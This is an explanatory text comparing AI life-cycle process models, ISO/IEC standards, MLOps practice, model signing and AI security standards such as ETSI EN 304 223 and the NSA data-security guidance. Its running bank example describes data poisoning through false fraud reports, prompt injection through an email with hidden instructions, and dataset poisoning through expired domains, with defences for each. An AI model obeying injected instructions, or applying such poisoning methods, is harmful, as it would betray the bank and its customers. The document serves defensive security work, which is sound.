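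ISO/IEC 22989 defines continuous learning narrowly, as incremental training that happens while the system is in operation. Its example life cycle labels the continuous validation stage "in case of continuous learning". A model that keeps changing may get worse, so it needs continued testing.

The bank's assistant doesn't learn in this way. Its parameters stay fixed after fine-tuning, so on a strict reading of the 22989 example nobody would have to test it again. The committee removed the condition in 5338 because a fixed model can fail too. The standard gives examples of what the testing can detect: data drift, concept drift and technical malfunctions.

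Data drift is a change in the inputs. For example, customers might start asking the assistant about a type of account that didn't exist when the bank collected its training conversations. Concept drift is a change in the right answer, such as when the bank alters its refund rules and the assistant keeps explaining the old ones. In both cases the model's parameters haven't changed since the bank tested them, but its answers have become wrong.

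That is a sound reason to test all deployed models, and it means the assistant is tested regularly when it otherwise would not have been. Like the causes of declining performance that Studer and colleagues list in CRISP-ML(Q), though, the examples don't include an attacker. A continuous validation team could run the same 500 customer questions through the assistant every week and find nothing wrong, because none of them contains hidden instructions like those in the malicious email. The process gives the bank a schedule and someone responsible for testing, but whether the tests would reveal an attack depends on what the bank puts in them.

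### The conformance rule

To conform to ISO/IEC 5338, an organisation must implement every process, activity and task in the standard, or justify and document the absence of any that aren't relevant to a system.

Under this rule, the bank's cash-machine team would have to carry out risk management and continuous validation, or write down why they don't apply so that an auditor could later read the reason. CRISP-DM, by contrast, doesn't include a step for considering tampering. The team could skip knowledge acquisition if its model doesn't use expert rules, but not for lack of time, because the rule excuses only irrelevant processes.

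The rule is weaker for AI than it looks. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For the supply process and several others, ISO/IEC write that the outcomes, activities and tasks of 15288 and 12207 "shall apply", that there are no additional tasks, and that organisations "should consider" the AI notes. The supplier of the bank's foundation model could therefore conform while ignoring the advice to negotiate monitoring. The new requirements for AI are mainly in the three AI-specific processes.

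ISO/IEC 5338 is also loosely enforced. Van der Veer describes it as a way to structure and improve engineering, not a certification scheme in its own right. In the same family, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is for governing AI across an organisation.

### Security, risk, data acquisition and disposal in 5338

No process in ISO/IEC 5338 has "security" in its name. The word appears in clause 5.1, which describes how AI systems differ from traditional ones. One difference is that AI systems may act autonomously, making fast and complex decisions in place of people. They can therefore need extra attention to ensure fairness, security, safety, privacy and several other properties, and the need grows with the harm the system could do.

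The stated reason for attending to security is therefore the system's own power to cause harm. Another entry in the same clause would have been a better place to discuss attackers. It explains that a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so teams must pay particular attention to data quality. Learning from data also makes a model vulnerable to data poisoning, but the entry doesn't draw that conclusion.

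Van der Veer mentions one note that directly concerns security. Software engineers normally work with anonymous test data, while people who build models need the real, sensitive records. The bank's data scientists had real customer conversations on their machines when they fine-tuned the assistant, so a stolen laptop would matter more than in most software projects.

Risk management, clause 6.3.4, is one of the technical management processes and takes up about two pages. The committee also refers to it under portfolio management, where organisations should consider AI risks when deciding which projects to fund, and points to ISO/IEC 23894 for more on the subject. It is doubtful how much this helps against attacks. The software-security foundation OWASP judges in its AI security guide, *General controls*, that 5338 covers the process of managing AI risk but has the same gap as 23894, which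 relies on a further document for security threats. OWASP considers that document less comprehensive than its own catalogue.

OWASP is comparing ISO/IEC 5338 with its own work, and van der Veer has worked on both, but the bank example makes the point easy to check. A risk process requires a team to identify risks, estimate them and decide what to do, but a team that has never heard of prompt injection will not list it as a risk. The team needs a catalogue of attacks from another source.

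Data acquisition appears in two places, and the difference between them matters for poisoning. If the bank buys fraud records from another company, the acquisition process in clause 6.1.1 applies. The committee extends this process from products and services to data. It lists cost, dependence on the seller, continuity, availability, data rights and legal rules as problems to expect, but not the possibility that somebody has altered the data. It also warns that contracts for training data are very hard to formalise. A contract can specify the number of records and the columns, but hardly whether a model trained on them will work.

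The bank's customer reports arrive through its own app, not through a purchase from the attacker, so they fall under AI data engineering (clause 6.4.8), which also covers data provenance.

ISO/IEC 5338 covers disposal in about a page, in clause 6.4.17, the last of the technical processes. One of van der Veer's notes on the standard, "Consider data destruction", almost certainly refers to this clause. Disposal would require the bank to decide what happens to its archived classifiers and the records used to build them, and CRISP-DM has no task for that decision.

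### CRISP-DM, 23053 and 5338 side by side

The matches in the table are approximate. CRISP-DM's two rounds of testing, in modelling and in evaluation, roughly correspond to verification and validation in ISO/IEC 5338. CRISP-DM has little that corresponds to the standard's processes for architecture, design and integration. The lower rows, which cover work that begins after a model is in use, have the most gaps.

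| CRISP-DM phase | 23053 pipeline step | 5338 processes |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | None | Business or mission analysis; stakeholder needs and requirements definition; system requirements definition |
| Data understanding | Data acquisition | AI data engineering; acquisition, if the data comes from another organisation |
| Data preparation | Data preparation | AI data engineering |
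| Modelling | Modelling; part of verification and validation | Implementation; verification; knowledge acquisition for heuristic models |
| Evaluation | Verification and validation | Validation |
| Deployment | Model deployment | Transition |
| Deployment (a plan for monitoring and maintenance) | Operation | Operation; maintenance; continuous validation |
| None | None | Disposal |
| Business understanding (one list of risks for the project) | None | Risk management, in any stage |

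## How the models were extended for operations and foundation models

CRISP-DM and the 23053 pipeline describe how to build one model. The bank builds a new fraud classifier every week, so it also needs to repeat the work efficiently, tell the versions apart and return to an earlier one. The assistant raises a different problem because another company did most of the work on it before the bank's project began. Practitioners have extended the older process models to cover both cases.

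### MLOps, from versioned data to a released model

MLOps is the practice of building, releasing and running machine-learning systems with as much automation as possible. It grew out of DevOps, in which development and operations staff share tools and responsibility. Google Cloud's *MLOps* describes how many businesses work before adopting these practices. Data scientists run every step by hand and give the finished model to engineers. The businesses release a new version perhaps twice a year and don't log the model's predictions, so they can't tell when the predictions get worse.

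The first improvement is to keep versions of more than code. Programmers already store every earlier state of their code, but code alone will not reproduce a trained model. *MLOps Challenges in Multi-Organization Setup* (2021) extends version control to the training datasets, the models and their monitored output. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024) recommends consistent version numbers for the data, settings and algorithm used in one iteration, and a clear rule for what counts as an iteration. At the bank, one weekly run could be an iteration, so that "week 48" identifies a dataset, a set of scripts and a classifier.

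Automated building and testing come next. In ordinary software, a server rebuilds and tests the program whenever somebody changes the code. Google Cloud extends the tests to the data, its schema and the trained model. The pipeline validates the data before training. If records break the schema, the pipeline stops and the data scientists investigate. If they fit the schema but their statistics have changed a lot, Google Cloud takes this as a sign that the world has changed, and the pipeline retrains the model.

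That second rule can help an attacker. The 200 false reports are too few to shift the overall statistics, but a campaign of valid records large enough to do so would trigger the retraining that puts its false labels into the model.

After training, the pipeline compares the new model with the current one and checks that its accuracy is consistent across segments of the data, such as customer regions. It then puts the model into a model registry, which stores trained models and their versions. A separate metadata store records each run: which versions of the scripts ran, who or what started them, the settings, where the prepared data is, the test results, and a pointer to the previous model in case the team needs to restore it. *Practitioners guide to MLOps* (Salama, Kazmierczak and Schut, 2021) lists the registry and run tracking among 11 capabilities that a team needs, none of them named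 for security. The registry still needs protection, because an attacker who can write to it can replace the classifier directly, without needing false reports.

Deployment is usually gradual. In a canary deployment, the bank would send a small share of live payments to the new classifier and the rest to the old one, then compare the results. This exposes crashes and sudden jumps in blocked payments, but not a weakness that the attacker leaves unused for the first few days.

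*AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a working example, a cloud platform for scientific research. Its automated pipelines build a container image (a package holding a model and the software it needs), publish it in a registry and update the platform's record of the model's provenance. A monitoring tool, DriftWatch, warns the developer when the model's performance starts to fall and it needs retraining.

### The trigger that starts the next round

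Google Cloud lists five events that can start a retraining run: a person asks for it, a scheduled date comes, new data arrives, the model's performance drops, or the distribution of incoming data changes. The bank's weekly run uses the schedule. Fixed schedules and thresholds are common and simple, but *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) calls them brittle, because a setting that suits one period causes too many or too few retrainings in another. Labels also arrive late. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraud, and until then the bank cannot count it as a miss.

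Retraining is only one possible response. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) also allows for sending the problem back to the developers for new experiments. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers retraining, alerting a person, and returning to an earlier version. It notes that practitioners already do all three, while the drift detectors and self-updating models of earlier research include neither alerts nor rollbacks.

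The choice between retraining and restoring an earlier version matters most when an attacker has caused the decline. Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it does further damage if the newest data contains planted labels. In that case, the bank should go back to a version from before the attack. The performance figures may look the same as in ordinary drift, so a rule of always retraining will sometimes help the attacker.

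MLOps turns a project into a loop with no final stage. In CRISP-DM, a team deploys a model and writes a final report, whereas in Google Cloud's automated version of MLOps, it deploys the whole training pipeline, which keeps producing and releasing models as older ones are retired. With this automation, the bank's requirement that a new classifier catch 85% of frauds would become a line in a settings file, which the head of fraud operations would approve once instead of approving about fifty classifiers a year. Any attack that leaves recall above 85% would then pass without human review.

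The people who use the model may not notice the changes either. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which the same input produces a different output after an update and the user cannot tell why. A fraud analyst who had learned when to trust a classifier's scores would then be relying on experience with the old version. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's purpose. The paper points out that routine retraining may not count as a substantial modification but can still change how far people should rely on the system. It proposes telling each group of users about changes above a set threshold, because the model would become outdated without updates and users would stop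 reading the notices if every update were announced.

### What foundation models add

The loop described so far assumes that one organisation collects the data, trains the model and can retrain it. The bank cannot retrain its assistant's foundation model from scratch. Foundation models also involve several kinds of work that older process models omit or mention only in passing.

Pre-training is the long initial training on a broad collection of data. For a language model, the algorithm takes a passage such as "your card has been blocked" and adjusts the model to predict each word from the words before it. The next word serves as the label, so people don't have to write labels and can't falsify them by sending in false reports. However, anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into the collection.

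The bank could fine-tune the model by changing all its parameters, or it could leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that works alongside the original. An adapter costs less to train, but the bank then has to keep track of two files from two sources.

In training on human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. A separate scoring model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. If another AI model makes the choices instead, the method is called AI feedback. These choices are training data, so an attacker who can alter them can change which answers the language model learns to prefer.

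Red-teaming means attacking one's own system. At the bank, testers might send the assistant emails with hidden instructions and see whether it follows them. CRISP-DM's evaluation phase checks a model against business goals, while red-teamers look for inputs that nobody considered when setting those goals.

Retrieval happens while the system is in use. When a customer asks about refunds, the software uses the question to search the bank's documents and places matching passages in the model's context window, the text that the model can take in at one time. The window also holds the bank's standing instructions and the customer's question. If an employee edits the refund page in the morning, the answers change by the afternoon without a training run, and so without the checks that the bank applies to training data.

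A model connected to tools can act by writing a request, such as "look up account 4471", which the surrounding software carries out. Without tools, the worst result of the malicious email would be a strange reply.

To reproduce one of the assistant's answers, the bank therefore needs to keep versions of the model, the standing instructions, the documents and the tool permissions. It also needs a broader definition of drift. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes prompt drift, a change in how users interact with the model, and alignment drift, in which safety or cultural standards change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Neither necessarily shows up in a weekly accuracy figure.

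### Nineteen stages in one list

Foundjem and colleagues combine the old and new work in one list of 19 stages based on CRISP-DM, ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 23053. The table lists each stage with its approximate match in the older models and the organisation that does the work for the bank's assistant.

| Stage | Closest match in the older models | Who does it for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem definition and requirements | Business understanding (CRISP-DM) | Provider and bank |
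| 2. Data collection | Data acquisition (23053) | Provider and bank |
| 3. Data labelling | AI data engineering (5338) | Provider and bank |
| 4. Data governance and security | No separate stage | Provider and bank |
| 5. Data preprocessing and augmentation | Data preparation (CRISP-DM, 23053) | Provider and bank |
| 6. Feature engineering or tokenisation (splitting text into units) | Data preparation (CRISP-DM) | Provider |
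| 7. Pre-training | Modelling (23053) | Provider |
| 8. Fine-tuning | Transfer learning (23053), but not as a step | Bank |
| 9. Training on human or AI feedback | No separate stage | Provider |
| 10. Evaluation and validation | Evaluation (CRISP-DM) | Provider and bank |
| 11. Security testing and red-teaming | No separate stage | Provider and bank |
| 12. Packaging and registration | No separate stage | Provider and bank |
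| 13. Deployment | Deployment (CRISP-DM, 23053) | Bank |
| 14. Retrieval, tools and agents at run time | No separate stage | Bank |
| 15. Monitoring | Operation and monitoring (22989) | Bank |
| 16. Guardrails and policy enforcement | No separate stage | Bank |
| 17. Incident response and rollback | No separate stage | Bank |
| 18. Continuous learning or retraining | Maintenance (5338) | Provider and bank |
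| 19. Archiving and decommissioning | Retirement (22989); disposal (5338) | Provider and bank |

Four of the 19 items on the list (data governance and security, red-teaming, guardrails, and incident response) deal directly with misuse or attack. A team that followed the list would at least have to decide who does each of them, which CRISP-DM does not require.

The list is less convincing as a sequence. Guardrails, monitoring and incident response run at the same time, and in ISO usage they are closer to processes than to stages. The order also suits the provider better than the bank. Foundjem and colleagues place training on feedback after fine-tuning, but the bank fine-tuned a model that had already been trained on feedback. The bank's fine-tuning could therefore weaken behaviour that the provider had instilled, and the provider's earlier red-teaming would not reveal this.

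Foundjem and colleagues reduce the list to five broad phases for sorting threats: data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning, alignment (their name for training on feedback), and deployment and use. Evaluation, red-teaming and decommissioning are no longer separate phases, so an attack on the test data has no obvious place.

### The draft amendments to 22989 and 23053

ISO and IEC proposed a smaller change in August 2025, when they released draft amendments on generative AI to both standards for a vote. The draft for 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds 17 definitions, including "foundation model", "large language model", "transformer", "token", "prompt" and "retrieval-augmented generation system". It also explains retrieval and self-supervised learning, describes AI alignment as the effort to keep a system's use and results in line with human values and expectations, and introduces generative AI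 in a new clause. For prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, it refers to a separate standard on security threats, ISO/IEC 27090.

The definition of "prompt" covers input that gives overarching instructions on how to process the rest. By this definition, the bank's standing instructions are a prompt and the malicious email is material to process, but a definition cannot make the model distinguish between them.

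None of the 17 definitions covers pre-training, training on feedback, red-teaming or the use of tools. DIN, the German standards body, mentions only added terms in its summary of the 22989 draft, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025). Its summary of the 23053 draft says that ISO/IEC have added the topic of generative AI. Neither of these short summaries mentions a change to the eight-stage life cycle or the six-step pipeline. The ISO/IEC version of the 23053 draft is listed at two pages, which leaves little room for a new pipeline.

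Voting on both drafts closed in November 2025, but neither amendment had been published by the middle of 2026. ISO/IEC plans the European edition for 17 March 2027. ISO/IEC also registered a second amendment to 23053 in October 2025, and it was still in preparation in June 2026. Until the amendments are published, their text may change and nobody may cite them as international standards, so the bank cannot yet rely on their definitions in a contract.

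### One model, several owners

Suppose the bank had bought its assistant ready-made. One company would have pre-trained the model, a software firm would have fine-tuned it on banking conversations, and the bank would have deployed it. If the assistant then gave odd answers to one kind of question, none of the three could trace the fault alone, because the bank would have the logs, the software firm the fine-tuning data, and the first company the pre-training data.

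ISO/IEC 5338 covers this in its acquisition and supply processes. The bank would acquire the assistant from the software firm, which would have acquired the model from the company that trained it. This works best when the parties negotiate a contract at every step. A firm that downloads a free model accepts a licence and has nobody to negotiate with over the monitoring that 5338 recommends. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for a new standard on generative-AI risk. According to the proposal, existing ISO standards do not identify who is responsible for addressing those risks. The new standard would assign that responsibility across the life cycle.

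Regulators also have to decide when the life cycle starts, because legal duties run from that point. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the life cycle of a general-purpose model (the AI Act's term for roughly what others call a foundation model) starts with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same life cycle. As a rough criterion, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Fine-tuning on support conversations would use a tiny fraction of that, so the bank remains a deployer.

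The Commission starts the life cycle at the training run, later than ISO/IEC 22989, which starts it at inception. A provider gathers and filters its data before the run, so someone who planted text on the web a month earlier would have attacked a model whose life cycle, by the Commission's definition, had not begun. The provider must still document its training data, but the Commission's start date is a poor guide to when protection should begin.

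### Model cards and bills of materials

Since no owner sees the model's whole history, each has to pass information to the next. The simplest way to do this is with a model card, a short document in which the provider describes the model's intended uses, training data, test results and known weaknesses. The card would show the bank, for example, that the provider had tested the model mostly in English. But a card contains only what its writer knew and chose to include, and a description such as "a broad collection of web text" gives the bank almost no information about whether the training data was poisoned.

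A bill of materials is a list of components that a computer can search. Software companies already use bills of materials to record the libraries in a program, with their names, versions and suppliers. Bills of materials for AI also list the datasets and models from which a model derives, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, support this.

The lists become useful when a component later turns out to be bad. If researchers found that attackers had altered a public dataset, the bank could search its lists for that dataset. The assistant's entry would point to the software firm's fine-tuned model, that model's entry to the foundation model, and the foundation model's entry to its data. The search would fail if any owner had left its part blank. It would also fail if the provider had recorded the dataset's name but not its version, because the bank could not tell whether the provider's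 copy predated the tampering.

### Signing model files

Cryptographic signing shows that the file on the bank's server is the one the provider released, while the two documents only describe the model. Suppose the provider releases its model as 30 files, of which 28 hold the parameters, one holds the settings, and one holds the tokeniser that splits text into units.

1. The provider runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256. The result is a string of 64 characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one.
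2. It writes the 30 file names and their hashes into one list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the provider holds. The signature is a value that depends on both the manifest and the key.
4. It publishes the files, the manifest, the signature and usually a certificate, in which a third party vouches that the matching public key belongs to the provider.
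5. The bank downloads everything, checks the certificate and uses the public key to test the signature. The test fails if anyone has altered the manifest or signed it with a different key.
6. The bank hashes the 30 files itself and compares the results with the manifest. It should also reject missing or additional files, because an unlisted file has no hash to compare.

The manifest should also cover small files such as the settings and the tokeniser, because an attacker could change either one to alter the model's behaviour without touching its parameters.

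The reliability of the signature check depends on where the bank got the public key. If the key came from the same web page as the model, an attacker who took over the page could replace the files, the signature and the key together. Some systems avoid long-lived keys. The signer proves an identity, such as a company account, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The bank then has to know which identity to expect. A check at download does not detect changes made while the file sits on a server for six months, so the bank should repeat the check each time it loads the model.

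A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, accurate or free of poisoning. If the foundation model learned hidden behaviour from poisoned web text, the provider will sign it in good faith and every signature check will succeed. If the bank signed its own classifiers, the one trained on the 200 false reports would also get a valid signature. An attacker who uploads a harmful model to a sharing site can sign it with their own key. A signature also doesn't show that the key was still secret, that the model card is true, or that no newer version has replaced this one after somebody found a fault.

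Fine-tuning also breaks the link, because changing the parameters changes their hashes and the provider's signature no longer matches. The bank then has to sign the new files itself and record which original it started from. If the bank trained an adapter instead, the provider's signature on the original files stays valid but does not cover the adapter, which also affects every answer the assistant gives.

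## The view that every stage needs its own security controls

CRISP-DM, the ISO/IEC standards and the guides to MLOps give little attention to attackers. One way to fix this is to keep their stages and add security controls to each. Cyber agencies in Britain and the United States have recommended this since 2023, and a European standard now takes the same approach.

### The case for a control at every stage

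The main argument for this view is that attacks arrive at different times. The false customer reports enter the bank's systems with the training data, while the malicious email arrives long after training has finished. Checking only the training data would miss the email, and checking only the assistant's inputs would still let the bank train a fraud classifier on the false reports. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* calls for security to be a core requirement throughout the life cycle and warns that it often comes second when development moves fast.

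Late discovery also costs more. If someone questions a false report on the day it arrives, the bank only has to make a telephone call, but if no one finds it for two months, the bank has eight or nine suspect classifiers and has to work out which of their decisions to trust. When the NCSC announced the guidelines, it recalled a speech in which its head, Lindy Cameron, had warned about the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems.

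The people who can act also differ from stage to stage. The team that runs the bank's app can see which device sent a customer report, but the data scientists receive only a table of payments and labels. The engineers who connect the assistant to email, not the provider of the foundation model, decide where it may send messages. A single security team at the end of the project would have to reconstruct what each of these groups knows.

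A list of security controls ordered by stage is easy to teach and audit. A new data scientist can start with the entries for data preparation, and an auditor can go down the list and ask for a document for each entry.

These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on how attacks work. The agencies don't compare organisations that followed such a list with organisations that didn't.

### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

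The NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the guidelines in November 2023. According to CISA (2023), 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed them. Contributors included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The guidelines cover secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

An early report, SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), called the practices "a curious collection of common sense suggestions". That is partly fair, since much of the advice on access controls, backups and suppliers would suit any software. But some of it is specific to machine learning. For example, the NCSC advises treating a model from another organisation as untrusted code, because loading the file could run an attacker's program on the bank's computers.

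The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then turned the advice into requirements in a draft code of 12 principles, and asked for comments between May and August 2024. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports 123 responses. The plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard was supported by 80% of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question about it, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure support for the code among people who follow the subject, not how well it prevents attacks.

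In response to the comments, DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on what happens when a system reaches the end of its life, and published the result in January 2025 as the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*.

DSIT had always meant to take the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In April 2025 ETSI issued it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In May ETSI published its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which gives examples for each provision. On 8 December 2025 ETSI adopted a European standard, EN 304 223, with the same title as the specification.

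ETSI hardly changed the provisions when it turned the specification into a standard, but it did change the status of the references. The specification classed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the text, including a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework. The standard, EN 304 223, makes all outside documents optional reading, so the bank can conform without studying any of them.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. This requirement doesn't oblige a bank to follow the standard. Estonia's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directives or regulations.

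### Three roles and 49 requirements

ETSI divides most of the work among three roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys the model or system in its own infrastructure or maintains it. A data custodian controls who may use the data and protects its integrity. DSIT's draft had called this last role "data controller", a term that already has another meaning in data protection law.

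One organisation can hold several roles, and the bank holds all three for its fraud classifier. For the assistant, the company that trained the foundation model is a developer. The bank is also a developer because it fine-tuned the model, so it can't leave the developer's duties to its supplier.

EN 304 223 has 72 numbered provisions. The table counts the 49 that contain at least one "shall" as mandatory, because "shall" marks a requirement, as in ISO standards. The other 23 are only recommendations. The table groups the principles under ETSI's five stages, which it calls phases.

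| Stage | Principle | Main roles | Mandatory provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developer, operator, custodian | 4 of 5 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developer, operator | 8 of 9 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developer, operator | 5 of 7 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developer, operator | 1 of 5 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developer, operator, custodian | 6 of 7 |
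| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developer, operator | 5 of 6 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developer, operator, custodian | 6 of 6 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developer | 3 of 6 |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | Developer, operator | 2 of 6 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users | Mainly operator | 4 of 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches | Developer, operator | 2 of 4 |
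| | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developer, operator | 1 of 4 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developer, operator, with custodian | 2 of 2 |

Most of the obligations apply early in the life cycle. In design and development, 40 of 57 provisions are mandatory, compared with three of eight in maintenance. When an attack such as the malicious email reaches a running system, most of the provisions for that stage are therefore recommendations.

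### Secure design: principles 1 to 4

Under principle 1, an organisation must include AI security in its staff training and adapt the training to each person's job. The bank staff who handle customer reports would then learn what data poisoning is.

Principle 2 applies before a project begins. When deciding whether to build a system, the developer or operator must write down the problem it is meant to solve, the security risks and the ways to reduce them. The team forecasting demand at the bank's cash machines would have to ask who could tamper with its figures. Developers and operators must also check outside suppliers and components, and give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems.

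Another provision under principle 2 requires them to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but no auditor could confirm that a system does. ETSI concedes, under principle 3, that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies.

Principle 3 covers threat modelling, in which a team works out who might attack a system, how, and what the team could do in response. The analysis is mandatory, but ETSI only recommends that it address particular attacks, and names data poisoning and two privacy attacks. Prompt injection appears in ETSI's introduction but in none of the 72 provisions, so the bank could meet every explicit requirement without considering the malicious email. The bank must repeat the analysis when it adds or changes a setting. Operators may weigh the cost of a control against the risk. If a developer can't remove a threat,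 it must tell the operator, who must tell the users.

Principle 4 is mostly advice about keeping people able to oversee the system. Its one requirement is that an organisation that counts human oversight as a control must build and maintain technical measures to support it. If the bank relied on the head of fraud operations to approve new classifiers, it would have to give that person more information than one recall figure.

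### Secure development: principles 5 to 9

Principle 5 requires version control, recovery plans that cover attacks on AI, and an inventory of assets and how they depend on one another. It also requires data checks, which the organisation must repeat whenever it revises a model in response to user feedback. Customer reports are user feedback, so the bank would have to check them every week.

DSIT's draft required the ability to restore a known good state, but DSIT made it a recommendation after comments from respondents. A bank that has trained classifiers on false reports needs this ability.

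Principle 6, on infrastructure, requires access controls on data, models and training pipelines, separate environments for development, and limits on outside use of the model. Organisations must also publish a policy explaining how outsiders can report a weakness, and prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery.

All six provisions of principle 7 are mandatory. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the documentation with users. Developers and operators must re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so the bank couldn't rely on the provider's test results alone. Operators must also tell users before updating a model. The fraud analysts would get about fifty notices a year for the weekly classifier and might stop reading them, as Ferrario and Hatherley warned about frequent updates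 in general.

Principle 8 requires developers to document where public training data came from. ETSI's reason is that people usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. A record of sources lets a developer check whether a newly reported attack affected its data. ETSI recommends but does not require recording each page's address and the time of collection, which would make this check easy. Keeping a log of changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an assistant receives, is also only a recommendation. Developers must publish hashes of model components that they pass to others, for the reasons already given for signing model files.

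Under principle 9, developers must test systems for security before release, and operators must test them before deployment. ETSI recommends independent testers. DSIT cut back its more detailed draft provisions on testing after some respondents objected to the detail and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming.

### From deployment to end of life: principles 10 to 13

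Principle 10 requires operators to tell users how the system will use and store their data, explain its limitations and likely failures, and inform them of security updates. The bank would have to tell customers that it uses their reports for retraining, and fraudsters could read that notice too.

Principle 11 requires developers to supply security updates where possible, and to have a plan for cases where they can't. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing its security again, but doesn't define "major", so the bank could decide that a classifier retrained on 100,000 new records is a minor update.

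Under principle 12, operators must log what the system and its users do, and are advised to analyse the logs and monitor performance over time.

Principle 13 covers the transfer or decommissioning of a model. The developer or operator must involve the data custodian and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The 2023 guidelines mentioned decommissioning only in passing.

### A table of controls from problem definition to decommissioning

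The US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published more detailed advice on data security in May 2025. Their guide, *AI Data Security*, follows six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The table combines its advice with ETSI's provisions and adds separate rows for labelling, choosing an outside model and retraining. The last column shows what an auditor could ask to see.

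| Stage | Main threat | Control | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | The team never considers an attacker | Threat model and risk assessment | Dated assessment with planned controls |
| Data collection | Poisoned or replaced data | Provenance record; hash check on arrival | Source, time and hash of each item |
| Labelling and preparation | False labels; tampering by staff | Data checks before each training run; signed changes | List of rejected records; signature on each new version |
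| Choice of an outside model | Hidden behaviour or harmful code in the file | Supplier checks; repeated evaluations; isolated loading | Written justification; test results |
| Training and fine-tuning | Theft or alteration of data and parameters | Separate environment; minimal access; database check | Access log; result of the database check |
| Evaluation | A weakness that accuracy tests miss | Security tests, preferably by outsiders | Test report |
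| Deployment | Extraction; excessive permissions | Query limits; minimal permissions | Settings; list of permissions and their risks |
| Operation | Evasion; prompt injection | Logging and analysis; incident plan | Logs; record of alerts and responses |
| Retraining and updates | Poisoning through user feedback | Repeated data checks and security tests; a version to restore | Version history; new test report |
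| Decommissioning | Data and model files left behind | Secure deletion | Deletion record |

### How the controls work

To build a threat model, the bank's team could list every artefact and ask who can change it and who can read it. For customer reports, the answer to the first question is anyone who controls an account, and for incoming email it is anyone in the world. The team would therefore have both attacks on its list before it had trained anything.

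NSA recommends keeping the provenance record in an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones. At the bank, the first entry for a customer report would give the account, the device and the time. If an analyst later corrected the label, the analyst would add a second entry with a digital signature. The ledger doesn't show whether a report is true, but once the bank learned which accounts the attacker had taken over, it could use the ledger to find all 200 reports and every classifier trained on them.

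Hash checks guard against a different attack, in which someone replaces the content that a dataset links to. Some large public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put new content at the old address. NSA estimates that an attacker can often buy control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for roughly $1,000, and that $60 can be enough for one image collection, COYO-700M. If the curator stored a hash of each item when listing it, anyone who downloads the item can compute the hash again and discard the item if the two differ.

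This doesn't help with pages that a developer collects directly from the web, because no trusted earlier version exists for comparison. For those, NSA suggests accepting a picture and its caption, for example, only if the pair appears on many different websites. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before the copying starts. NSA reports an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and recommends copying the pages in random order or holding edits back for review. The bank can't do any of this for its foundation model, but it can ask whether the provider did.

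Before each training run, the team removes statistically unusual records. The records planted in the bank's data look ordinary, so this may not catch them. NSA also suggests adding more clean data to outnumber the poisoned records, provided there are few of them. Suppose the bank doubled its dataset by adding 100,000 honestly labelled payments. The poisoned share of the whole dataset would then be just 0.1%. But only about 200 of the added payments would fit the attacker's pattern, so the attacker's share of the records that fit it would fall from a half to a third.

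In a separate training environment, the bank keeps its customer records on dedicated computers and gives each person and program only the access the job requires. Someone who broke into the office network would not automatically reach the records or the model's parameters. NSA adds a check at the start of each run, when the bank verifies the training database's certificate. If the check fails, the bank stops the training and audits the database for changes.

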